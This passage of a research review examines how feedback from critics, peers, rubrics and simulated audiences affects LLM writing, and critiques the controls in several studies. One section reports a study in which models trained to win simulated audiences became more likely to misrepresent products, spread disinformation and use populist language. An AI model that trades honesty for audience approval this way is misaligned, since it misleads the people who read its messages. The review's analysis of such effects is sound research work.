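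The same five people judged every pair, so the result depends on their tastes. Hong and colleagues call them expert annotators and say they know enough English to assess long comic texts and are familiar with the questions. The researchers acknowledge that people of other cultures and ages might judge the monologues differently.

### More aggressive humour

Hong and colleagues' abstract mentions "occasional increases in aggressive humor". In their results, the aggression score rose by 0.42 points on average, about as much as the craft score. Humour at the speaker's own expense also increased, while friendly humour barely changed. A higher aggression score isn't necessarily bad, since a sharp joke may be a better one. Larger gains in craft tended to go with larger increases in aggression, though the correlation was modest (0.289).

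In a baseline routine about an office birthday, a colleague forgets to sign the card and the cake comes in chocolate, chocolate or chocolate. In the discussion version, the performer tells a coworker who calls the vanilla cake life-changing, "It's cake from aisle six, Brenda." Having a clearer target makes the second routine both more pointed and more hostile.

Hong and colleagues suggest that edgy material draws more distinctive reactions from the community, which the memory could then pass on to later monologues. But the audience's tastes were also part of the design. The critic Luna supports performers who push boundaries even if they alienate mainstream audiences. Another critic, Clara, approves of stirring up conflict around a topic because it engages people, and an audience member named Theo sees comedy as a tool for shock. Other characters prefer warmth or object to crude jokes, so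 the club doesn't uniformly favor aggression. Rerunning the simulation with a gentler audience would show how much of the increase comes from these personas.

Hong and colleagues also state that only 20–25% of the pairs improved in craft without increasing the risky qualities, but their calculation does not support this. They gave each pair one score for benefit and another for safety, and counted the 57 pairs (22.8%) that were above average on both. Because the average monologue became more aggressive, a pair could be above average for safety and still have become more aggressive. The correlation between the two scores was also close to zero (−0.046), and if the scores were unrelated, about a quarter of pairs would be above average on both. Half of the safety score came from the question about moral pressure, where the raters' agreement was so low (an intraclass correlation of 0.127) that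 it may have been no better than chance.

### What else the discussion added

Besides feedback, the discussion supplied several things that the baseline performers lacked, the first of which was text to work from. Language models tend to pick up the style of their context, and the discussion contains pages of lively, opinionated talk about comedy. This might make a monologue more conversational even if none of the comments contained useful advice. Banter about an unrelated subject could have a similar effect.

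The discussion also gives performers a record of earlier material. A performer who reads a comment praising one joke and complaining about another learns what the club has already heard, and can build on a successful idea or avoid repeating it. The baseline performers had no such record. Giving them their own old monologues would have provided one without any feedback.

The discussion version also used much more computation than the baseline, because critics and audience members wrote a whole discussion for every five monologues. With the same amount of computation, the baseline performers could have written several monologues each and kept the best.

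Some of the performers' personas depend on feedback. Emma's describes her as carefully studying audience reactions and criticism to refine her work, and Max's describes him as adapting his material to what audiences like. Both versions use the same personas, but the baseline gives the performers no audience reactions to study or adapt to, while the discussion version does.

Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain, and none of them requires the feedback to be public. The researchers could have isolated the effect of making feedback public by having each critic comment alone and passing a similar number of comments to the performers.

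One model played every role, so the discussion could not give the performers new information about the five human raters' tastes, and its 29 critics and audience members added less than 29 independent reviewers would have. The raters still preferred the discussion monologues, so the discussion must have either led the model to use helpful information it already had or moved its style in a direction they liked.

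### The missing self-critique version

The experiment also has no version in which performers criticise their own work. Hong and colleagues wanted to study lasting public reception because earlier research had concentrated on prompts and feedback on individual texts. Leaving out private reflection suits that aim, since having performers also write notes to themselves would have made it harder to tell whether the notes or the discussion had helped.

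A third version with private notes and no discussion would have avoided this problem and allowed a direct comparison. After each round, the performers could have reread their monologues and saved comments about as long as those in the discussion memory. Without such a version, the result shows that discussion was better than no feedback, but not that it was better than self-critique.

Self-critique can also change stand-up material considerably. In *Stand-Up and Deliver*, a master's thesis at the University of Kent, Hills had several commercial models draft, criticise and revise long comic stories. The models identified structural flaws and changed the pacing, coherence and joke structure. Hills concludes that it remains unclear whether the routines would work on stage, which would take expert judges or live performances to determine. The thesis covers different models and tasks from the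 comedy club, so its results can't substitute for the missing version.

### One history of fifty rounds

Hong and colleagues appear to have run each version only once, so the 250 pairs are not independent tests. The five monologues in a round share a topic, and all the discussion monologues after the first round draw on one growing memory. A particularly good or bad comment in the second round could make many later monologues better or worse.

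The reported 95% confidence interval for the win rate, 69.9% to 80.5%, assumes the pairs are independent. The five pairs in each round share a topic, so the interval should be wider. Even if each round counted as a single pair, the interval would be about 64% to 87%, still well above 50%. Chance differences between topics are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Measuring how much the outcome would change with a different history of comments would require more runs.

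The first round provides a check on the experiment. The memory is still empty, so performers in both versions should have the same input and neither version should have an advantage. A consistent advantage in this round would mean that the versions differed in some unintended way. Hong and colleagues show the results for individual rounds only in a graph and do not discuss the first round. A single first round would be weak evidence anyway, because it contains just five pairs. With no real effect, discussion would still win at least four of them about 19% of the time. Restarting the club many times and comparing only the first monologues would be a much better check and would take little extra work.

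If the benefit comes from accumulating feedback, it might grow over time. Hong and colleagues report that the advantages in craft and social response remained mostly positive across rounds, which they present as a sign of stability, but they report no test of whether the advantages increased. The experiment could have detected only a large increase. Even if the pairs were independent, a comparison of the two 25-round halves would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the win rate rose by about 15 percentage points.

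The feedback could be useful even if the trend is flat, because the memory has a size limit and a performer may be getting as much discussion after a few rounds as after 50. Later rounds would then help only if the larger archive contained better comments or closer matches to the topic. But we would also expect a benefit that appeared at once and never grew if any lively text in the context were enough to produce it. A clear upward trend would have been better evidence that the performers were learning from their audience.

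Length is another possible explanation. People may prefer longer texts, but Hong and colleagues give only an overall average length, not one for each version. In the published excerpts, the discussion version is shorter in the "Reply All" example and longer in the birthday example. Hong and colleagues promise to release the monologues, the discussions and the complete event logs, which other researchers could use to compare the lengths, examine the first round and test for a trend.

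### Training models to please an audience

The increase in aggressive humour raises the question of what else a writer may do to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025) studied this in sales, elections and social media. They use the title of their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, to mean competitive success that sacrifices safe and honest behaviour.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches and posts about news articles. Their prompts required them to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people gave their thoughts on both and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all of these people, as it did the comedy audience. Their personas came from a collection of character biographies. One shopper, for example, was Dorothy from *The Wizard of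 Oz*.

The comedy club puts feedback in the context, but El and Zou used it to train the models and so changed their weights. In the simpler of their two methods, the model learned to produce the message that most of the audience had chosen. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member had thought. Training minimised

L = −log π(m* | a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

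Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, a is the source material, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m* is the winner and tᵢ is audience member i's written reaction. The first term rewards the model for making the winning message more likely, and the second rewards it for predicting the reactions. The weight λ was 1.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the results for training with text feedback. The win rates are against the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. The harm figures are the percentages of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

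| Task and type of harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen harm | Llama win rate | Llama harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9 → 1.3 | 55.9% | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: populist language | 53.0% | 26.7 → 29.9 | 54.9% | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2 | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8 | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 57.5% | 1.6 → 1.9 | 52.4% | 1.0 → 1.4 |

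Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons in the table. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the number as at least 78. The exception was Llama on social media, where it became less likely to post disinformation.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, so disinformation remained uncommon. The test for disinformation was also narrow, flagging any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained on choices alone and the rise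 from Llama trained with text feedback.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city or the country. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation and populist language again increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The side effects depended partly on who was in the audience, as they may have in the comedy club.

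The study also lacks a version trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase in harm could come from the additional training rather than the audience's preferences.

The written reactions added little to the choices. In direct comparisons, models trained with text feedback beat those trained on choices alone by an average of 50.2% to 49.8% in sales, 51.2% to 48.8% in elections and 51.6% to 48.4% on social media. When GPT-4o-mini was both the writer and the audience with biographies, text feedback did slightly worse than choices alone. El and Zou suggest that a writer may partly be learning the audience's style from written reactions, which would leave less to learn when both are the same model.

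The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants in an online survey chose between product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

The simulated shoppers could not penalise false claims because they saw only the two pitches, not the original product description. A pitch that invented a silicone case could therefore win their votes. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage such inventions because they can draw on outside knowledge. For example, a customer who was promised a silicone case and received a plastic one could complain.

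## Self, peer and trained critics in open-ended writing

The comedy experiment compared discussion against no feedback at all, so it did not test whether other agents are better critics than the writer itself. Studies of stories, essays and other open-ended text have used criticism from fellow writers, larger models, specially trained critics and scoring guides. Few include a writer that criticises its own work, but some come close enough to allow a comparison.

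### Three science-fiction writers review one another

Li and colleagues tested fellow writers as critics. They used 100 prompts for science-fiction stories of about 300 words, and in the main experiment a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote all the stories. They compared five methods:

- **Single agent:** one writer produces one story and gets no feedback.
- **Teacher:** a teacher gives general advice, students write drafts, and the students revise after the teacher comments.
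- **Debate:** the writers attack gaps in logic and weak originality in one another's drafts, then refine their own.
- **Discussion:** the writers read one another's drafts over several rounds and update their own, but nobody has the job of criticising.
- **LLM Review:** three writers draft alone, comment on one another's drafts and revise without seeing the others' revisions.

Every method except the single agent and debate gave the agents personas, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the table shows the average of those scores. The other columns show how far the stories departed from about 1,000 classic science-fiction books.

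| Method | Average score | Difference in words | Difference in meaning | Added spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.54 | 2.233 | 0.345 | 0.0138 |
| Teacher | 3.64 | 2.356 | 0.393 | 0.0160 |
| Debate | 3.74 | 2.501 | 0.424 | 0.0175 |
| Discussion | 3.84 | 2.597 | 0.435 | 0.0208 |
| LLM Review | 4.00 | 2.638 | 0.441 | 0.0211 |

The difference in words is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

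D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the frequency of word x in the story and q(x) its frequency in the books. The difference in meaning is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a sentence and the closest passage in the books. Added spread measures how much a story widens the range of meanings the books already cover. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high values can reflect randomness rather than good writing.

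LLM Review came first on every measure in the table, but the average scores may not show what improved. On the use of scientific concepts, the single agent averaged 3.62 with a standard deviation of 1.14, while LLM Review averaged 3.98 with a standard deviation of only 0.24. The single agent's figures would fit a case in which 9% of its stories scored zero and the rest scored 3.98. Its typical story would then have been as good as one from LLM Review, and the loop would have helped mainly by replacing failed stories. Other distributions would also fit, so checking this would require the individual scores.

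The experiment doesn't include a writer that criticises and revises its own story, so it can't show whether the gain came from the peers or from extra rounds of work. LLM Review also uses about nine times as much compute as writing a single story, so the single agent could have used the same compute to write about nine stories and submit the best.

The extra computation also affects the paper's claim that a good feedback structure can replace a larger model. With LLM Review, the 1B version of Llama averaged 3.73, above the 3.54 of the 3B version working alone. But LLM Review takes nine times the work, so even on a model a third of the size, it uses roughly three times as much computation as generating one story with the larger model.

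Li and colleagues got the highest scores with three writers. Scores fell on all five qualities as they added more writers, and therefore more critics, probably because useful comments became harder to pick out.

Nine students also rated stories from LLM Review. Their averages of 3.94 to 4.02 were close to GPT-4o's, which suggests that the model scored these stories on roughly the same scale as people. The students never saw the other methods' stories, so their ratings don't show that readers would prefer LLM Review.

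### Do shared drafts make stories alike?

Li and colleagues based the design of LLM Review on research on human brainstorming, in which groups often produce fewer and less original ideas than the same people working alone. They argue that writers who keep reading one another's latest drafts will pick up the same phrases and themes, which would make their stories alike. Sharing criticism need not have this effect, because a writer can learn what to work on from a comment such as "the alien's motive is unclear" without seeing another writer's solution.

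LLM Review only partly separates the two, because the writers have to read one another's first drafts in order to review them.

The results offer little support for the idea that reading other drafts pulls stories towards familiar material. If it did, the discussion method should have produced the most familiar stories, but its stories were much further from the classics than the single agent's and almost as far as LLM Review's. Discussion scored 0.435 for distance in meaning and LLM Review scored 0.441, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of either figure. Discussion scored slightly higher on another measure, the improbability of the chosen words under the writing model's own predictions.

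More importantly, all of these measures compare stories with old books or with the model's own predictions, not with one another. Three writers could produce stories with the same premise, and each would still count as novel if no classic shared it. The argument about shared drafts is plausible but remains untested. A direct test would measure the average similarity among the three stories written for each prompt under each method.

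### The writer's own criticism or a larger model's

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, come closer to comparing self-critique with outside criticism. They used WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests in six fields, including literature, education and marketing. A model judge scores each text against criteria specific to the request.

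In one test, the same writer revised the same draft twice, once with criticism from a smaller model and once with criticism from a larger one. Three of the writers were the same model as one of their critics. The table shows how scores on ten-point scales changed with the larger critic.

| Writer | Smaller critic → larger critic | Quality of the criticism | How fully the writer followed it | Improvement in the text |
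|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Same model → Qwen3-32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same model → 70B Llama | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B → same model | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Replacing self-critique with criticism from a model four to nine times the size improved the text by only 0.09 to 0.15 points. The improvement grew more, by 0.31 to 0.56 points, when Kim and colleagues kept the draft and the criticism fixed and had a larger model write the revision.

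In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, better criticism led to a worse revision. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. Qwen3-8B advised itself to add a former rival and expand the mentor's role, and it largely did so. The larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. A judge scored this criticism 9.00, compared with 8.33 for the self-critique, but Qwen3-8B adopted only isolated pieces of it. Qwen3-8B scored 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for following its own. Kim and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it occurs.

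The larger critics came from the same model family as the writers, so a critic from another family might have helped more.

### Training a critic for one writer

If good advice is useless to a writer that can't carry it out, a critic should learn what its writer can do. Kim and colleagues trained one in this way. Their critic read a draft by Qwen3-8B and wrote four different critiques, and the writer revised the draft once for each. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, then looked at the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together, and rated four things:

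- whether the critique identified a real and important weakness;
- whether the writer followed it;
- whether the aspect it addressed got better;
- whether the critique and revision stayed true to the request.

After these ratings, the judge gave an overall score r from 1 to 10. Training made each critique more or less likely according to how it compared with the others for the same draft:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the four scores) / (standard deviation of the four scores)

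Each group has the same draft and writer, so differences in the score mostly reflect the critique and chance variation in how the writer revises. Asking whether the writer followed the advice also addresses a problem noted with Self-Refine, where a better second draft did not prove that the feedback was sound.

The whole process depends on the judge's opinion, so Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions as a second judge. Where both judges had a preference between two critiques of the same draft, they agreed 77.9% of the time.

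They then compared critics by having Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts once. The drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench.

| Critic | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, without special training | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for critiques that looked good | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic, rewarded when the revision was better | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic, rewarded with the combined score | 75.11 | +2.78 |

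A request to revise without any criticism added 0.97 points, so the large untrained critic contributed only about half a point beyond that. The small critic trained on the combined score contributed 1.81. Since this critic began as a copy of the writer's own model, the result suggests useful criticism doesn't have to come from a larger model. But the table has no row for an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show how much training improved on ordinary self-critique.

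Kim and colleagues also trained the writer to favor its revised texts over its first drafts. Its unaided first drafts then scored 75.96, or 76.72 when the researchers alternated between training the critic and the writer. A critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for a critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for one trained for a small Llama model.

Three students compared texts for 50 requests without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the trained writer's text in 42 cases and the original writer's in 3. They also preferred the trained writer's texts to those of a writer trained with gpt-oss-120B's criticism, by 35 to 7. The sample is small, but people judged both sides of the comparison, which they did not do for LLM Review.

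### Spotting a story's biggest problem

A critic must also identify which problem matters most. To test this, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, damaged 326 short stories by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models gave feedback on the damaged and original versions, and could reply that the text was perfect.

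A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a critic that called stories perfect at random would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 29% of the time, GPT-4 40% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 52%. These models are now old. Human raters found most of the models' comments specific and most of their suggestions correct, but the models often discussed small faults and missed the largest one. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a comment had found the biggest problem (0.33 on a scale like κ), which suggests even a five-sentence story may not have one obvious main fault.

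*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used those human ratings to train better critics. The training rewarded feedback that addressed the most serious problem, was specific to the story and proposed changes that would improve it. Both people and model judges preferred the resulting feedback to that of strong alternatives, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Practical suggestions contributed most to this preference.

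Stahl and colleagues evaluated the comments rather than stories revised with them, but readers may admire a comment that a particular writer can't use. Kim and colleagues found that a critic rewarded for good-looking critiques helped its writer less than one rewarded for advice the writer had followed successfully. The two projects used different tasks and rewards, so comparing them is only suggestive.

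### Criteria written by people and by models

A critic can also use a rubric, a scoring guide that lists the qualities a text needs and describes weak and strong performance on each. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric-based feedback with direct answers and with general feedback from a model, for six writers that received no further training.

In the rubric version, a small model called RubricGen-4B writes a rubric for each request. The writer drafts a text, receives a review based on the rubric and revises up to four times. The loop ends early if a draft earns 90% of the points. Otherwise, it returns the draft with the highest score.

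All six writers scored higher with rubric feedback than when they answered directly. Zhao and colleagues give exact scores for rubrics from different sources, but they show the scores for general feedback only in a plot. The table converts the WritingBench scores of three writers to a 100-point scale.

| Writer | Direct answer | Rubric curated by people | Rubric by Kimi-K2 | Rubric by RubricGen-4B |
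|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 79.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 86.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 84.0 with a rubric it had written itself, slightly higher than with the human-curated one. Each of the rubrics raised its score by at least four points, and its scores with different rubrics differed by less than three. The pattern was the same in literature and art, where it scored 83 when answering directly, 84.9 with either the human-curated or the self-written rubric, and 87.8 with RubricGen-4B's.

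The human-curated rubrics come closest to a human critic in these studies, but people supplied only the criteria. No person read a draft and reacted to it, so the rubrics could not convey that a reader had found a joke unfunny or a twist predictable. *PREFINE* (2025) also lacks a human critic and instead uses simulated users to criticise personalised stories.

As in RefineBench, part of the gain over direct answers may come from learning the criteria. The writer with feedback also submitted the best of several attempts, while the writer without feedback had only one.

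The Writer-R1 results suggest that criteria can substantially improve writing without any later criticism. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write with a rubric in its prompt, and its score for a single draft rose from 68.1 to 86.3, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached after rubric-guided revision. Four human experts also scored the trained model higher than the original, at 70.8 compared with 54.6.

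Much of this improvement came from training the writer on a larger model's best answers and then rewarding it for good scores. But rubrics also raised the writer's score after the first stage of training, from 72.5 to 81.6. When Zhao and colleagues instead used rubrics that a model had written in one step, without first collecting and merging possible criteria, the writer scored 71.9, about the same as without rubrics.

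### Turning outside criticism into the writer's own reflection

Reasoning models often check their work in mathematics but seem to check it much less when writing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *R2-Write* that extended reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition from 20.9 to 67.3, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. In writing tasks, the model mostly planned, and it rarely checked or revised its plans.

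Liu and colleagues therefore created examples of reasoning that included such checks:

1. A writer model produces a draft.
2. A judge model scores it against a rubric and explains what is wrong.
3. The writer restates the judge's comments as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...".
4. It revises the draft, and the program keeps the revision only if the judge gives it a higher score.

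Qwen3-8B was then trained on 3,000 of these examples. A separate judge provides the criticism during training, and afterwards the model generates similar criticism privately, without the judge.

A further stage of training rewarded both the final text and the reflections that led to it. A reflection earned +1 if it identified a real problem and proposed a suitable change that the final text then made, and −1 otherwise. Like Kim and colleagues' score, this reward depends on whether the writer acted on the advice, but here the advice is the writer's own. The reward also shortened the model's reasoning by about 20%, presumably by discouraging needless reflection.

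| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final texts only, without the reflections | 76.70 |
| Ordinary reasoning copied from a larger model | 78.82 |
| Reasoning with reflection and revision | 80.71 |
| Ordinary reasoning, then rewards for the final text | 80.22 |
| Reflection and revision, then rewards for the final text | 82.22 |
| Reflection and revision, then rewards for text and reflections | 83.80 |

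The full method gained 12 points, but most of that came from good examples and rewards rather than reflection. Reflection added 2.0 points over ordinary reasoning with the same kind of reward for the final text, and rewarding the reflections added another 1.6.

Liu and colleagues also examined cases where their model beat the version trained on ordinary reasoning. On WritingBench, about 70% of the useful revisions improved general qualities such as clarity and depth, 20% corrected facts or logic, and 10% fixed a missed requirement. The model learned from judges what counts as an improvement, so it may have picked up their preferences along with the habit of revising.

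### Gains and what they are measured against

*MUSE* (2026), a system that plans, writes and reviews stories, shows how much the size of a gain depends on the comparison. Averaged over four models, it scored 88.0 on WritingBench, compared with 84.4 for a single prompt without the system and 86.6 for the system without its review stage. Removing outline planning lowered the score to 85.8, so planning contributed more than criticism.

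In *WRitEer*, Yu and Sun (2026) report a much larger gain for a loop in which a reader scores the text, an editor improves the prompts and a writer tries again. On news text, their trained 7B writer averaged 8.39 out of 10 in this loop and 4.97 in an ordinary multi-turn conversation. But Claude Sonnet 4 both guided the loop and graded the results, so the writer could repeatedly adjust to its judge's preferences.

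The table sets these results beside those from Self-Refine and the comedy club. WritingBench gains are in points out of 100.

| Study | Critic | Compared with | Gain | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, dialogue | The writer | First draft | Preferred by 48% to 20% | The researchers, without labels |
| Hong and colleagues, comedy | Critics and audience on the writer's model | No discussion | Won 75.6% of pairs | Five people |
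| Li and colleagues | Two fellow writers on the same model | One story without feedback | 3.54 → 4.00 out of 5 | GPT-4o |
| Li and colleagues | Two fellow writers on the same model | Discussion of shared drafts | 3.84 → 4.00 out of 5 | GPT-4o |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Self-critique by Qwen3-8B | +0.9 | WritingBench model |
| Kim and colleagues | 8B critic trained for the writer | Untrained 120B critic | +1.3 | WritingBench model |
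| Zhao and colleagues | Feedback based on RubricGen-4B's rubric | Direct answer, three writers | +5.1 to +6.8 | WritingBench model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Feedback based on RubricGen-4B's rubric | Human-curated rubric, three writers | 0 to +2.6 | WritingBench model |
| Liu and colleagues | The writer, after training on a judge's criticism | Ordinary reasoning with rewards for the text | +3.6 | WritingBench model |
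| *MUSE* | Review stage | Same system without review | +1.4 | WritingBench model |
| Yu and Sun | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary conversation | 4.97 → 8.39 out of 10 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

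## Placebo feedback, plain revision and equal budgets

How much criticism appears to help depends partly on what it is compared with, because a writer that receives feedback usually also gets another attempt, a longer context, more model calls and often a fuller statement of the task. The work or the comments may also carry a label attributing them to somebody else. Any of these can change the result even if the advice is worthless.

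Researchers can test for each one with a control arm, a version of the experiment that includes the extra but not the advice.

| What comes with the feedback | Control arm | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | Content-free revision: a bare request to improve the draft | Proposals for research papers |
| More text in the context | Placebo feedback: the usual form with scrambled or unrelated content | Tests for computer programs |
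| More model calls | Equal-budget comparison: independent attempts at the same cost | Code repair, puzzles, debates between agents |
| A fuller statement of the task | The same information in the first prompt | Texts that must include listed concepts |
| A label saying whose work it is | The same text under another label | Planted errors in mathematics |

### Giving the first draft a fair chance

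*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on self-correction up to May 2024. It separates three questions that many studies had conflated: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result is better than what other methods would produce. Answering either of the first two requires a first draft that is the best the model can produce with all the information available to the critic. Answering the third requires a comparison with strong methods that use a similar amount of computation.

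Many studies had neither a placebo-feedback control nor a plain-revision control. Some experiments on removing harmful language never asked for a harmless text in the first prompt, so the revision prompt was the first to ask for one clearly. Huang and colleagues controlled for this problem in Self-Refine's concept task by adding one sentence to the first prompt, which improved results more than the whole loop did.

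Outside information can create the same imbalance. In one system that Kamoi and colleagues discuss, the model searches the web to check its answer but not to write it. The system may still be useful, but its gain over the first draft includes the benefit of searching, which the model could also have done before writing that draft. Running a program doesn't create this imbalance, because the model has to write the program first.

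Readers' reactions can convey information that was available before the first draft or information that depends on the draft. For example, a writer could learn in advance that a newsletter's subscribers dislike puns, but their reaction to a particular joke doesn't exist until they have read it.

Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone let a model correct its own answers in general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Stav and colleagues later found larger gains on logic problems, which fits this pattern.

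### Revising without advice

A second draft may be better, or at least different, just because somebody asked for one. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, measured this effect on research proposals. GPT-4o read the title and abstract of a paper, proposed the paper that should come next, and revised its proposal twice. The experiment used 150 source papers and four kinds of revision:

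- **Plain revision:** the model read only "Revise your proposal: write an improved version."
- **Reviewer:** a separate GPT-4o call judged whether the proposal was a real follow-up or a rephrasing, and suggested improvements.
- **Distance score:** the model learned how similar its proposal was to the source paper and whether to move further away.
- **Future score:** the model learned how similar its proposal was to the closest real paper that later cited the source.

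The main measure was the proposal's "step" away from the source paper, defined as the drop in cosine similarity between their embeddings. The table shows the changes over two revisions.

| Kind of revision | Fall in similarity to the source paper | Fall in similarity to the closest later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain revision | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Reviewer | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Distance score | 0.087 | 0.041 |
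| Future score | 0.032 | 0.012 |

Plain revision produced about half of the change seen with the distance score and over two-thirds of the change seen with the reviewer. Without the plain-revision arm, the full 0.063 change would have been attributed to the reviewer. Feedback still had an effect beyond plain revision. Aguilar Martín confirmed this on 150 new papers, where the reviewer lengthened the step by 0.023 more than plain revision did. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, plain revision accounted for a third to two-fifths of the change.

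Moving further from its source doesn't necessarily make a proposal better. It may just have become irrelevant, and nobody rated these proposals for quality. They also became less similar to the papers that actually followed, but this doesn't prove they got worse, because moving away from a source tends to reduce similarity to everything near it. The later papers are also an imperfect standard, since two model labellers judged that only 3.9% of them continued the source's own work and that most of the others cited it as background or for comparison.

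Aguilar Martín therefore measured the direction of the change separately from its length. To check that this measure would detect useful guidance, Aguilar Martín showed GPT-4o the title of one real later paper before it revised its proposals. The proposals then turned towards the other later papers by 0.032 more than under plain revision. The reviewer's comments produced about 13% of that extra turn, but the uncertainty ranged from −32% to 46%, so they may have given no useful direction.

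The future score was strictly grounded feedback, since it came from papers the model could not have seen, but it did not bring the proposals closer to those papers. A single number shows how close a proposal is but not what to change, while a title contains information the writer can use to revise.

In Kim and colleagues' study of trained critics, plain revision likewise supplied about a third of the best critic's gain.

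### Scrambled feedback

Plain revision removes the feedback text along with the advice in it. Placebo feedback replaces that text with useless text of the same kind. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built such a placebo in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, for a task where they could measure the result precisely.

A model read a programming problem and wrote tests to catch faulty solutions. The score was the percentage of real faulty programs that the tests caught, counting only programs that had played no part in the feedback. The researchers first discarded any test on which programs known to be acceptable disagreed. They then compared three procedures with the same number of places for candidate tests:

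1. **Plain:** the model wrote tests in three independent calls.
2. **Real feedback:** the model wrote tests in three rounds. Before the second and third, it saw its earlier tests, which faulty programs each had caught, and which programs remained.
3. **Placebo:** the model went through the same rounds with a report of the same form. The report kept the number of programs caught but randomly changed which test had caught which program.

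The total effect of the feedback loop then splits into two parts:

real − plain = (placebo − plain) + (real − placebo)

The first part is the effect of working in rounds with a report in the context, including a rough sense of progress. The second is the value of knowing each test's exact result. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Placebo − plain | Real − placebo | Total: real − plain |
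|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 138 tasks | −11.39 | +1.99 | −9.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 138 tasks | +4.47 | +0.28 | +4.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 114 earlier tasks | −6.24 | +0.13 | −6.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 114 earlier tasks | +3.23 | −0.50 | +2.73 |

Compared with the plain arm, real feedback and the placebo had nearly the same effects, improving Qwen3.5's results and worsening Qwen2.5's. Without the placebo arm, researchers would have attributed these effects to the feedback itself. Liang and colleagues explain that the stronger model handled the more complicated prompt better, while the weaker one failed many tests because of formatting errors.

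The value of the accurate details remains uncertain. Qwen2.5's gain of 1.99 points had a 95% interval of 0.08 to 3.88. Liang and colleagues had decided beforehand that the smallest difference that mattered was 2 points, which the interval neither establishes nor rules out. When they kept equal numbers of usable tests from the two arms, the difference fell to −0.30 points. Real feedback may therefore have helped Qwen2.5 mostly by leading it to produce more usable tests.

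The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers designed the placebo for the 114 tasks after seeing the results of real feedback. For the 138 tasks, they lowered the required number of faulty programs from 20 to 18 because too few tasks qualified, but did so before running the models. The placebo also still included how many programs the model had caught, though not which ones, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback as a whole is useless.

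### When random words do as well as real advice

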